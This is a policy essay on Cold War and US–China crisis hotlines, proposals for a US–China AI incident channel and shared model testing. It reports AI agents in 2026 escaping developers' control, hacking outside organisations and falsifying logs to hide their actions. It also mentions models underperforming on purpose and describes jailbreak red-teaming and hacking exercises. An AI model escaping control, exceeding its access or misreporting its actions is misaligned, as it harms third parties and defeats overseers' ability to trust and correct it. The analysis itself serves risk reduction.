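The idea of a direct line was older than the Cuban Missile Crisis. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace it to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials. Both governments proposed versions in 1962, but the Soviet one was part of a plan for general disarmament and could not be adopted separately. After the crisis, the United States argued that the two sides could adopt such measures one at a time, and the Soviet Union accepted the hotline in April 1963. They signed the agreement on 20 June and opened the line on 30 August. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls this the two countries' first bilateral arms control agreement, although it was a confidence-building measure and limited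 no weapons.

The hotline with Moscow carried text between teletype machines, which print messages typed elsewhere, though it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Its designers chose text because phone calls could lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations, while written messages gave leaders time to think. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. The main circuit was a cable, with a radio circuit as backup. A Finnish farmer accidentally ploughed through the cable in 1965. According to FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), each government prepared the tapes that encrypted its own messages and delivered them through the other's embassy. Each also promised "prompt delivery" of any message to its head of government. The two countries later added satellite circuits, fax and email.

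Nobody sent a substantive message on the line until 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Department of State's *Editorial Note* records that a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, arrived in Washington at 7:59 a.m. President Lyndon Johnson approved a reply at 8:47. The archival note to Johnson's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) records that American operators sent it at 8:57 and Soviet operators received it at 8:59, an hour after Kosygin's message had arrived.

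By 10 June the two sides had sent 20 messages, most of them about arranging a ceasefire. But Kosygin also used the line to threaten military action, warning that a clash could lead to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet towards Syria. Simon and Simon found that the line was poorly suited to negotiation and so fast that useful information from ordinary diplomats arrived too late. They also point out that Soviet leaders did not use it in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped to prevent the fighting.

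Later uses were similarly mixed. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message intended to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Neither side is known to have used it during the Able Archer exercise of 1983, when Soviet officials apparently mistook a NATO war game for preparations to attack. *Call me maybe*, a study for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, describes a case that more closely resembles an AI accident. In December 1984 the Soviet Union reportedly used the line to warn that it had launched a missile by mistake, apparently towards Hamburg. The missile crashed in Finland. The study notes that there is little historical evidence for this episode.

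It is therefore hard to say how much the line has contributed to peace. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes of use in the Cold War. Freeman and McFarland (2026) write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that the two powers used it dozens of times. That may be a count of messages, since a single episode can include twenty. Neither government has published a full list. But the records from 1967 show that both leaders answered each other's messages within hours, even when they were angry.

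### Routines for accidents and incidents

The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not specify which events required a message. On 30 September 1971, the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that required them to use the hotline to report accidents with nuclear weapons and to warn of military activities the other side might misunderstand, such as missile launches. Officials who learned of an accident therefore no longer had to decide whether it was wise to tell a rival.

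The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set safety rules for US and Soviet naval ships and aircraft, which often followed one another at close range. The two navies also met every year to review incidents. Miller explains that one purpose was to let officers settle a mishap themselves before it became a crisis for their leaders. According to Ruhl, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, has suggested the agreement as a model for the United States and China.

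In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. These permanent offices, staffed around the clock, exchange the notifications that arms control treaties require, such as data on weapons. They can also pass urgent messages between officials below the president. The American centre has a director from the State Department and a senior military officer as deputy, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh. Because the staff send and receive messages regularly, they know the equipment, the forms and their counterparts before anything goes wrong.

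### The lines to Beijing

American officials considered proposing a hotline to China as early as 1971, but the two governments did not announce one until April 1998, two years after a confrontation over Taiwan. It was a secure telephone link between the presidents. US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said it would help them communicate "rapidly, directly and candidly".

The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the US and Chinese defence ministries, took years of talks. Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* reports that President George W. Bush raised it with President Hu Jintao in September 2007, and the Pentagon announced an agreement on 29 February 2008. In the first call, that April, Defense Secretary Robert Gates congratulated his Chinese counterpart on a promotion, according to Baker's *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

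Ordinary calls on the Defense Telephone Link require 48 hours' notice, and many writers cite this rule as if it covered every call. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link*, which the US and Chinese militaries agreed in September 2015, lets either side request a call with no notice in a crisis. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and may offer a substitute if the official the caller wants is unavailable. A fast call is still not guaranteed, because the arrangement is voluntary and the written reply may be a refusal. The two militaries should also review all proposed calls once a year.

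In September 2015, Xi and Obama agreed to create a hotline for cybercrime and promised not to support the theft of trade secrets. Their governments set up the hotline in 2016. Of the earlier hotlines, it is the closest in subject to an AI hotline, but Freeman and McFarland report no case of either side using it in a crisis.

A less prominent channel handles satellites. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Mishra in an interview (*China*, 2024) that the US military's space operations centre can warn its Chinese counterparts of imminent collisions without going through the foreign ministry or the embassies.

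### What happened in crises

Most of the best-documented cases come from Freeman and McFarland. The 2009 case comes from an Associated Press report published in Fortune, *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

| Date | Event | Attempt to communicate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Bill Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
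| April 2001 | A US Navy reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador calls the Chinese foreign ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
| March 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | US officials call the Chinese military | The telephone rings unanswered, and the two sides talk about 24 hours later |
| December 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | The Americans radio the ship and apparently do not use the Defense Telephone Link | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
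| Autumn 2020 | The Chinese military fears a US attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, calls his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link | Milley reassures him |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try to reach their counterparts | They fail |
| February 2023 | A US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States | Austin requests a call on the Defense Telephone Link | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declines |

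Accounts of the 2001 collision conflict. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, and *Call me maybe* also describes the Americans trying that line. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* quotes Michael Green, who later handled Asia policy in Bush's White House, as saying that Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. Freeman and McFarland mention only the ambassador's call to the foreign ministry, which was not a hotline call. Both attempts may have taken place, or somebody may have confused 12 hours with 12 calls. The Defense Telephone Link did not exist until 2008, so it cannot have failed in 2001.

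It is also unclear which line Austin and Milley tried in 2022. Elmgren and Koh say that China cancelled several related military dialogues but left the Defense Telephone Link dormant without formally suspending it. The evidence for 2023 is better. Some reports say that Austin's call went unanswered, but China's defence ministry publicly said it had refused the call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The equipment worked and the request arrived, but China's leaders didn't want to talk, and the 2015 procedure allowed them to refuse.

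According to Freeman and McFarland, participants in unofficial (Track 2) talks in 2020 passed China's fears of an attack to the US defence establishment, and Milley then made his call. Ruhl is more cautious, writing that the line was "reportedly" used and that Milley "allegedly" promised to call his counterpart before any attack. If the reports are right, the success depended on both channels, because the unofficial talks conveyed the warning and the official line conveyed an answer from someone with enough authority for Beijing to believe him.

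### Why Beijing leaves calls unanswered

One explanation is that few people in China are allowed to answer. Zhao told Mishra that an incoming defence call reportedly goes first to a telecommunications office at Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, which decides which military body should receive it. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* adds that Dong Jun, China's defence minister in 2024, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and so had no real power to make decisions. Freeman and McFarland say that junior officials who spoke to foreigners on their own initiative might be accused of being under foreign influence. Officials therefore wait for the top leaders to agree on a response, which can take days.

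Other Chinese explanations say the silence is deliberate. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted in China Brief, writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve" and to put pressure on the other side. Zhao says Chinese leaders fear that a good hotline would encourage American surveillance flights near the Chinese coast, because the United States could count on using the hotline to defuse any accident. The title of Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* refers to this worry. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of China's National Defense University also doubt that hotlines can resolve the deeper disputes between the two countries. On this view, preventing a collision requires American planes to stay away.

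The balance of power may matter too. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow were military equals, whereas China is weaker than the United States and cannot risk being as open. He still supports a new line between regional commanders, so not all Chinese scholars are sceptical of hotlines.

American officials describe much of the same behaviour more critically. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, accused China of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the Americans raised a sensitive issue, he said, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but then "nothing would happen".

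China Brief concludes from this pattern that when Beijing doesn't answer, its leaders see no immediate danger of escalation, and that when they do answer, they are worried. The contrast between 2020 and 2023 fits, because an American attack would have been far more serious for China than an argument over a balloon. But relying on this in a crisis would be risky, because the leaders may also be silent while they are still deciding what to say.

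China's other hotlines suggest that its political system and its view of hotlines don't always prevent communication. Chinese and Indian officers have at least six lines along their disputed border, and battalion and brigade commanders can use them immediately. China has agreed to a naval hotline with Vietnam at a time of good relations, but it has left calls from the Philippines unanswered during maritime disputes. Chinese officers answer when their leaders have authorized them in advance and see a benefit in talking.

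### Conditions for a line that works

Past experience supports using hotlines regularly, with some qualifications. Press reports cited by Miller describe American and Russian officers calling each other up to ten or twelve times a day to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, argues instead that Washington and Beijing should first build trust and reserve their hotline for true emergencies. The Washington–Moscow line partly supports his view, since it worked in 1967 after nearly four years without a substantive message, but leaders on both sides wanted to talk. Sedney's experience also shows that test calls and greetings do little to prepare people for difficult subjects. Practice probably helps more when people exchange the kind of information they would need in an emergency, as they did at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

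Agreed procedures matter because the two sides may disagree about what counts as an emergency. The Americans thought the balloon was the sort of event the Defense Telephone Link existed for, but the Chinese defence ministry did not treat it that way. The 2015 procedure explains how to request a crisis call but, unlike the 1971 accidents agreement, does not itself list the events that should lead to one. Even with a clear list, countries may not call. According to *Call me maybe*, India and Pakistan reportedly did not use their hotline when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022.

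A written channel could reduce the difficulty. Freeman and McFarland describe Ruhl's suggestion of a text system that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without replying to it. A junior officer in Beijing could then confirm to the Americans that their warning had arrived while the leadership decided what to do.

A hotline still needs someone with the authority to give a substantive answer. Under the 1963 agreement, every message went to the head of government. The Chinese–Indian border lines instead let local commanders deal with local problems. Both arrangements are easier to use than a call between defence ministers if the Chinese minister needs permission to speak. The satellite channel may be the most useful precedent for an urgent technical warning, because the people who receive the warning can understand the danger and act without first settling a political dispute.

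## The proposed AI crisis hotline

An AI hotline would let US and Chinese officials share or request information before either side retaliates for an incident it has mistaken for an attack. An AI system built in one country could do damage in the other because it malfunctioned or because someone stole it, and the victim's government could conclude that its rival had attacked. The rival government may know that this is wrong, or it may not yet know that anything has happened.

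States have hacked each other for decades without much escalation. Just Security attributes this partly to human operators, who carefully calibrated their operations. An AI agent that has escaped its developers' control has no operator to restrain it, and it may enter systems that no government would have chosen to attack. Hospitals and regional utilities are especially exposed because many already struggle to keep up with ordinary security practice.

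*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recounts such escapes from 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that internal models had hacked outside organisations. Officials in Beijing could easily mistake such an agent for an NSA operation. The evidence would be even more misleading if a criminal gang used a stolen American model, because the attack would leave traces of American technology.

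### From Ruhl's article to the White House

Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge proposed an AI hotline in the online journal Lawfare on 3 June 2024, about three weeks after the Geneva talks. Others had already suggested agreements on AI accidents. The US National Security Commission on AI had suggested one for autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) called on both countries to reduce the dangers of AI accidents.

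Ruhl worried that diplomats would agree on measures that suited existing models but would be out of date within months. A line for reporting accidents would stay useful however capable the models became. In one of Ruhl's two examples, an autonomous American military system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and US commanders want to tell the Chinese military that anything the system does is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system in a third country has begun accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and China and the United States have only minutes to act together.

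The governments could create a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. Ruhl also suggested an agreement like the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, under which each side might give notice of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. That would be much harder to accept than a telephone line, because a competitor can learn a good deal about a company's plans from the start of a large training run.

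Ruhl admitted that China had a history of ignoring crisis lines, but he saw this as a reason to work harder at building the habit of using them. But Washington and Moscow built that habit after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them both, and Ruhl's main point was that nobody should wait for a similar crisis over AI.

Other researchers took up the idea, including Lucy Luo, who examined the feasibility of a US–China AI hotline before joining the Carnegie Endowment as a visiting researcher, according to her profile there. By the spring of 2026, Kyle Chan had proposed an emergency channel and Kwan Yee Ng had proposed a no-blame hotline.

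In the week of the Beijing summit, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the White House was exploring an emergency channel with China, prompted by alarm over Mythos in both capitals. The newspaper described this as a revival, reporting that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious at Woodside in 2023 about wanting a "red phone for AI". The White House's record of that meeting mentions only talks about AI risk, and Julian Gewirtz remembered Beijing as reluctant at first, so Chinese interest in a hotline may have been weaker than the newspaper suggests.

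It is also unclear whether the White House meant a hotline. The official who briefed reporters on 10 May compared the channel to those the two countries have "in many areas that have intense focus", which could also describe regular scheduled meetings. Only the newspaper's unnamed officials called it an emergency channel.

A hotline was easier to support in Washington than most agreements with China. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, opposed binding commitments but accepted crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former State Department officer, told Semafor he was open to a channel but needed to see the details. In September the two governments agreed to establish one for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

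### The design by Elmgren and Koh

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the most detailed design for the hotline shortly after the Beijing summit. They thought existing lines were too slow for AI incidents, lacked staff who understood the technology, had no agreed procedures for such incidents and were too easily caught up in political quarrels.

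Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, falls into the wrong hands, serves a harmful purpose or behaves unexpectedly. It must endanger life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job, don't count. They then set out seven principles:

1. Only the United States and China take part, because they lead in frontier AI and more members would bring more agendas.
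2. The channel carries only technical information about incidents, and staff use it routinely so that it works when they need it.
3. Using it is voluntary. It creates no enforceable duties and gives neither side an advantage.
4. It covers shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft, misuse by non-state actors and unintended effects across borders. Governments handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere.
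5. Both governments recognise it formally, fund it over the long term and provide for its renewal.
6. Civilian agencies run it, because military contacts are often the first to suffer in a political dispute.
7. The governments can later widen its scope or admit other countries.

The third principle is the main reason to think the governments could agree on this. It leaves out Ruhl's notice of training runs, so neither side would have to reveal what its companies were building. Elmgren and Koh still worried that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it had with earlier channels. They thought the best protection was for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally, since neither would then be doing the other a favour. Their evidence that China is concerned is fairly good. Xi had recently singled out "technological loss of control", and China's national emergency plan of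 February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) also cites the plan as a sign that Chinese authorities take AI catastrophes seriously.

Three tiers determine when officials use the channel and how it works. Elmgren and Koh base them on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers. Information sharing is a continuing and often informal exchange in both directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually in one direction. Incident response means dealing with the event. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) presented the same three categories at a workshop in the United States on 14 May, the day Trump and Xi began their talks.

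For two governments, these categories suggest routine exchanges throughout the year, a notice when a serious incident occurs, and closer contact if both sides have to act. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like a legal duty. They want a standard form for notices, which the two sides could adapt from existing systems for classifying AI incidents.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical support from CAISI. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction line with Moscow, so it has suitable equipment and experience. An "AI Risk Reduction Center" could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. The foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could host the Chinese end. The CAC is the internet regulator, which assesses AI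 models before release and is close to the senior leadership. It might even lead, so that messages reached technical staff directly. The CAC is both a Communist Party body and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh think it should take part as a state body.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives reasons to doubt these pairings. It argues that in both countries the people who understand frontier models often lack authority, while those with authority cannot evaluate the models. CAISI has no power over model releases, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

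CAISI has no regulatory power, which matters less for a hotline that only passes on facts than for talks about restricting models. Its political weakness matters more, because someone has to decide within hours whether to tell China about an American company's accident. Without a standing instruction from the White House, CAISI's staff would probably wait for permission.

### An AI agent in a hospital network

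Kyle Chan told the US broadcaster VOA that a channel would probably be for incidents that do grave damage to people, property or the economy. His example was a hospital that has to stop working because an AI system has attacked its computers by accident. This could happen if an agent that an American company was testing escaped its test environment, reached the network of a hospital in Chengdu, and locked staff out of patient records.

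In the first hour, hospital staff know that their computers have failed but not why. Chinese officials may hear of the failure quickly. *AI Incident Reporting*, a review of reporting rules, describes a Chinese draft of December 2023 that would require notice to the authorities within one hour of a serious cyber incident, including one that interrupts the whole operation of critical information infrastructure for more than 30 minutes. If the hospital came under such a rule, the Chinese government would know about the damage before anyone in Washington did.

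By the third hour, investigators in China may have traced the intrusion to rented servers in the United States, but they still don't know whether a government, a criminal or nobody is directing it. This is the best moment for the CAC to ask CAISI whether it knows of an AI agent working from those servers. Asking would reveal a little about what Chinese investigators can detect, but much less than a public accusation would. Even "we are checking" would be useful, because it would give Beijing a reason to wait.

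The company may notice around the same time, or much later. In one of the 2026 intrusions, the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. Once the company knows, its legal duties are patchy. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights, and New York's law gives them about 72 hours to report. If a company took the full 72 hours, the US and Chinese governments would have to guess at what had happened for three days. Because these are state laws, a report could also reach state officials without reaching diplomats in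 Washington. The voluntary promises listed in Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) don't solve these problems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have pledged to inform governments about models that reach certain levels of capability, not about accidents.

The channel could still be useful without a duty to report. A large developer whose agent had got into a Chinese hospital's systems would have strong reasons to call CAISI at once, if only to avoid a much worse scandal later. A small company without contacts there might call its lawyers first. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but they argue that waiting for better ones would take too long.

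Suppose the company calls CAISI in the fifth hour. Officials must then decide whether the event is serious enough. It may not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition, because one hospital may not need a "large-scale response". It would probably meet Chan's test. Triolo suggests a lower trigger, under which governments would notify each other when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* goes further by proposing alerts even for some near misses, if they reveal a danger relevant to other developers or countries.

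The lower thresholds seem better for this purpose. In the fifth hour nobody knows whether the agent will stop at one hospital, and a government that waits for large-scale harm would give notice too late. Notices about minor incidents would also give the staff the regular practice that Elmgren and Koh want. The lower thresholds would produce many messages about trivial intrusions, but the staff could handle those in the routine exchanges.

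By the seventh hour, the State Department could send a notice giving the time of the escape, the servers the agent is using, the accounts it has created and the steps the company has taken to shut it down. The department would also state that a private company was running the agent and that the US government had not directed it. The notice need not include the model's weights, the company's training methods or the name of the customer who ordered the test.

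The flaw that let the agent in is harder to report. The hospital needs to know about it, but American hospitals may use the same software, and a full description would show how to attack them. The notice could say which product to disconnect and leave out the technical details until a fix exists. If US officials had learned of the break-in by spying on Chinese networks, an early notice might also reveal the spying, so they would probably prefer to wait for the company's own account. Triolo thought that how long an incident channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

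A government that had attacked the hospital deliberately could send much the same message, so Chinese officials should give little weight to the claim of an accident alone. The technical details are more useful because engineers in Chengdu can check them immediately. If the details help the hospital expel the agent, the sender loses its access, which an attacker would be reluctant to give up. But an attacker might sacrifice one operation to protect another, so even an accurate notice doesn't prove that the incident was an accident.

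This also makes it difficult to follow Elmgren and Koh's proposal to keep attribution out of the channel. They don't want officials to use it to argue about who was responsible, and they would send clearly hostile state acts elsewhere. But nobody in Beijing can yet tell whether this incident is a hostile act. The channel would have to accept incidents before the cause was known, and let each side describe its own country's systems without having to accuse the other.

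The reply may be the slowest step. Elmgren and Koh hope that notices can reach Chinese technical staff without first going up the political hierarchy. Notices could certainly do so, but a reply would probably still have to wait, because Chinese officials have a record of waiting for the leadership to agree on a response. If CAC engineers had permission to acknowledge a message and pass the server addresses to the hospital, they could do the most urgent work before the leaders decided anything.

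Now suppose the only line available required 48 hours' notice, as the Defense Telephone Link does for ordinary calls. A call requested by the Americans in the seventh hour would take place in the fifty-fifth. By then the hospital would have been without its records for more than two days, and Beijing might already have retaliated. Crisis calls might be quicker to arrange, but China could still refuse them. The callers would also be defence officials, who would have to get the facts from CAISI and rely on their Chinese counterparts to pass them to the CAC.

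The example is harder with the countries reversed. If a Chinese company ran the agent on its own servers and the agent attacked a hospital in Ohio, the company could send its government the same sort of facts. But if the model had open weights, someone in a third country might be running it, and neither its developer nor the CAC would have any record of that. Beijing could then truthfully say only that it knew nothing about the attack, which would sound evasive to Americans.

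Chinese companies are also less open about such problems. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones published detailed information on novel risks, while none of the Chinese ones did. The finding covers only published information, and the companies may tell their government much more, but the government might then keep it to itself. On Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer took China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that it would not share what had happened after a major AI incident. A confidential channel may reduce the embarrassment of admitting an accident but would not eliminate it. Ng's idea of a no-blame hotline addresses this directly, though no government can promise that the other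 country's press and legislature won't blame anyone.

### Military incidents and red lines

Elmgren and Koh's civilian channel is poorly suited to an accident between armed forces. In a September article from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the situation he feared: one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

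Jiang would combine the hotline with limits on military AI. He proposed that AI never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and he wanted further protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted both countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they could not use the same phrase for very different degrees of machine autonomy. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She told VOA that news of an incident affecting such systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

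Jiang and Sisson are probably right about that kind of incident, because the CAC could not order Chinese commanders to hold their fire. But a military hotline would have the same weaknesses as the Defense Telephone Link, and it would add little if Chinese officers still needed permission to answer. It would also work badly in the hospital case, because a Pentagon message about an intrusion into a Chinese hospital might itself suggest US military involvement.

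Triolo proposed a broader "crisis management mechanism" that would include red lines around AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander considered his plan too ambitious for the next phase of talks.

Combining red lines with a hotline could also delay warnings. If the two governments had agreed that no AI may attack a hospital, an American notice about Chengdu would be close to a confession, and officials might delay it while lawyers argued over the wording. But with red lines, both sides would know in advance which events are too serious to ignore, which the rules for the Defense Telephone Link do not specify. A list of events that call for a message would also make this clear, without declaring anybody guilty. Triolo's later remarks to VOA about thresholds for notification are closer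 to such a list.

The Center for American Progress made the simplest request, an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. This was the first of five results it wanted from the September talks. It acknowledged that such lines between the two countries have a mixed record, and it did not say which agencies should answer the phone.

| Proposal | Who would run it | What it would carry | Limits on AI |
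|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl, 2024 | A new line or the existing ones | Civilian and military incidents, and possibly notice of large training runs | None |
| Elmgren and Koh, 2026 | Civilian agencies with technical staff | Technical facts about incidents that threaten both countries | None |
| Jiang, in The Straits Times, 2026 | The two militaries | Word that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or under investigation | Red lines around nuclear weapons and critical infrastructure |
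| Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026 | The two governments | Crisis communication | Red lines in five areas |
| Center for American Progress, 2026 | Unspecified | Urgent safety concerns in real time | None attached to the line |

### Keeping the line open in a quarrel

All these proposals depend on someone answering the call. Kimmel warned that a hotline could go unused in a politically sensitive AI incident, just as an American call went unanswered during the balloon incident. Elmgren and Koh's main safeguard is to have civilians host the channel, which may make it a less obvious target for suspension. But Kimmel also notes that after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China suspended civilian talks on law enforcement and climate change as well as military talks.

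In September, Elmgren and a colleague, Sarah Godek, put more weight on regular meetings. Their paper, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a standing body modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. The body would develop shared definitions, exchange information, agree on how to notify each other of incidents and review each incident afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world.

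They argue from precedent that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some benefit. The reviews would be especially useful in the hospital case, because specialists could compare the American notice with the hospital engineers' findings weeks later, and China would learn whether the notice had been accurate. A few honest notices about small incidents would make it easier to believe a claim that a serious one was an accident. The July intrusions could be an early exercise, since the Center for American Progress wanted US officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on one of them and take questions.

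A political quarrel could stop these meetings too, but a written channel would still have some value if the two governments left the equipment running. The Americans could send the addresses of the servers attacking the hospital, and the engineers in Chengdu could use them even if no one in Beijing was willing to reply.

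## The proposal to exchange methods for testing models

On 13 May 2026, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment proposed that an official US–China dialogue start with the tests developers run to find out whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. This would address an earlier stage than a hotline, which carries news of an accident that has already happened. Singer compared the tests to the crash tests that cars go through before sale. But AI tests in both countries are new and mostly unstandardised. Unlike a car, a model also keeps changing after its release as developers update it, and users find new things it can do.

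He had made the case at greater length five weeks earlier in an essay with another AI researcher, Christina Knight. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) argued that the two countries should share how they look for dangers but not the specifics of what they find. It came out in Foreign Affairs on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and doesn't mention the model.

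They thought Chinese models needed the help more. In US government tests, common jailbreaks had drawn harmful answers from a 2025 model by the Chinese company DeepSeek 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. The gap may have narrowed since. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to jailbreak, and its agents harder to hijack, than other Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2 would still help users develop exploits.

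### How a test for extreme risks works

A tester starts with a particular harm, such as a small group releasing a virus that it has made more contagious. The Chinese developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI published a guide to such testing in November. The guide, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), covers where the model will run, who might misuse it and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. It focuses on "bottleneck" abilities, without which the attack would fail. For example, a group might have instructions for growing a virus but be unable to work out why its cultures keep dying.

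The tester then needs tasks that measure this ability. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes one that fits the example, finding the mistakes in a laboratory protocol. To test hacking, the lab used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text.

A low score may only mean that the model refused to help or did badly on purpose. Red teams therefore try to get past its refusals, usually with carefully worded prompts. With an open-weight model they should also retrain it, because an attacker could do the same. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave if misused, and that tampering with the model gives a better estimate of the upper bound.

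Testers also need a baseline for the score, since a model that repeats what any textbook explains adds little danger. Knight and Singer suggest "wet-lab proxy studies", in which people with different levels of expertise attempt harmless stand-ins for dangerous experiments in a secure laboratory. Some participants use an AI model, and others use only published literature. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices was one such study.

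The last step is to decide what score calls for action. Shanghai AI Lab uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Developers can release a model as usual if it is below the yellow line, and keep monitoring it. They should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it if it falls between the lines, and suspend its development or release if it crosses the red line. Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open-weight models because developers cannot control them after release. They also recommend weighing how well a society could withstand the harm. Two countries could therefore reasonably reach different decisions from the same score on the same test.

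### Why a good test can be dangerous to share

Matt Sheehan raised the main difficulty on ChinaTalk just before the summit. He said that learning how to test a model for an ability might indirectly help a developer build that ability.

This could happen with hacking exercises. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a program can check whether the model has found the hidden text. A developer can run an exercise once to measure a model, or run thousands of exercises to train it, rewarding each success. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 then scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If CAISI gave Chinese testers a better set of exercises,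 Chinese developers could use it to train a model to hack better. Wet-lab studies are much harder to misuse in this way, because each result takes people days or weeks of work.

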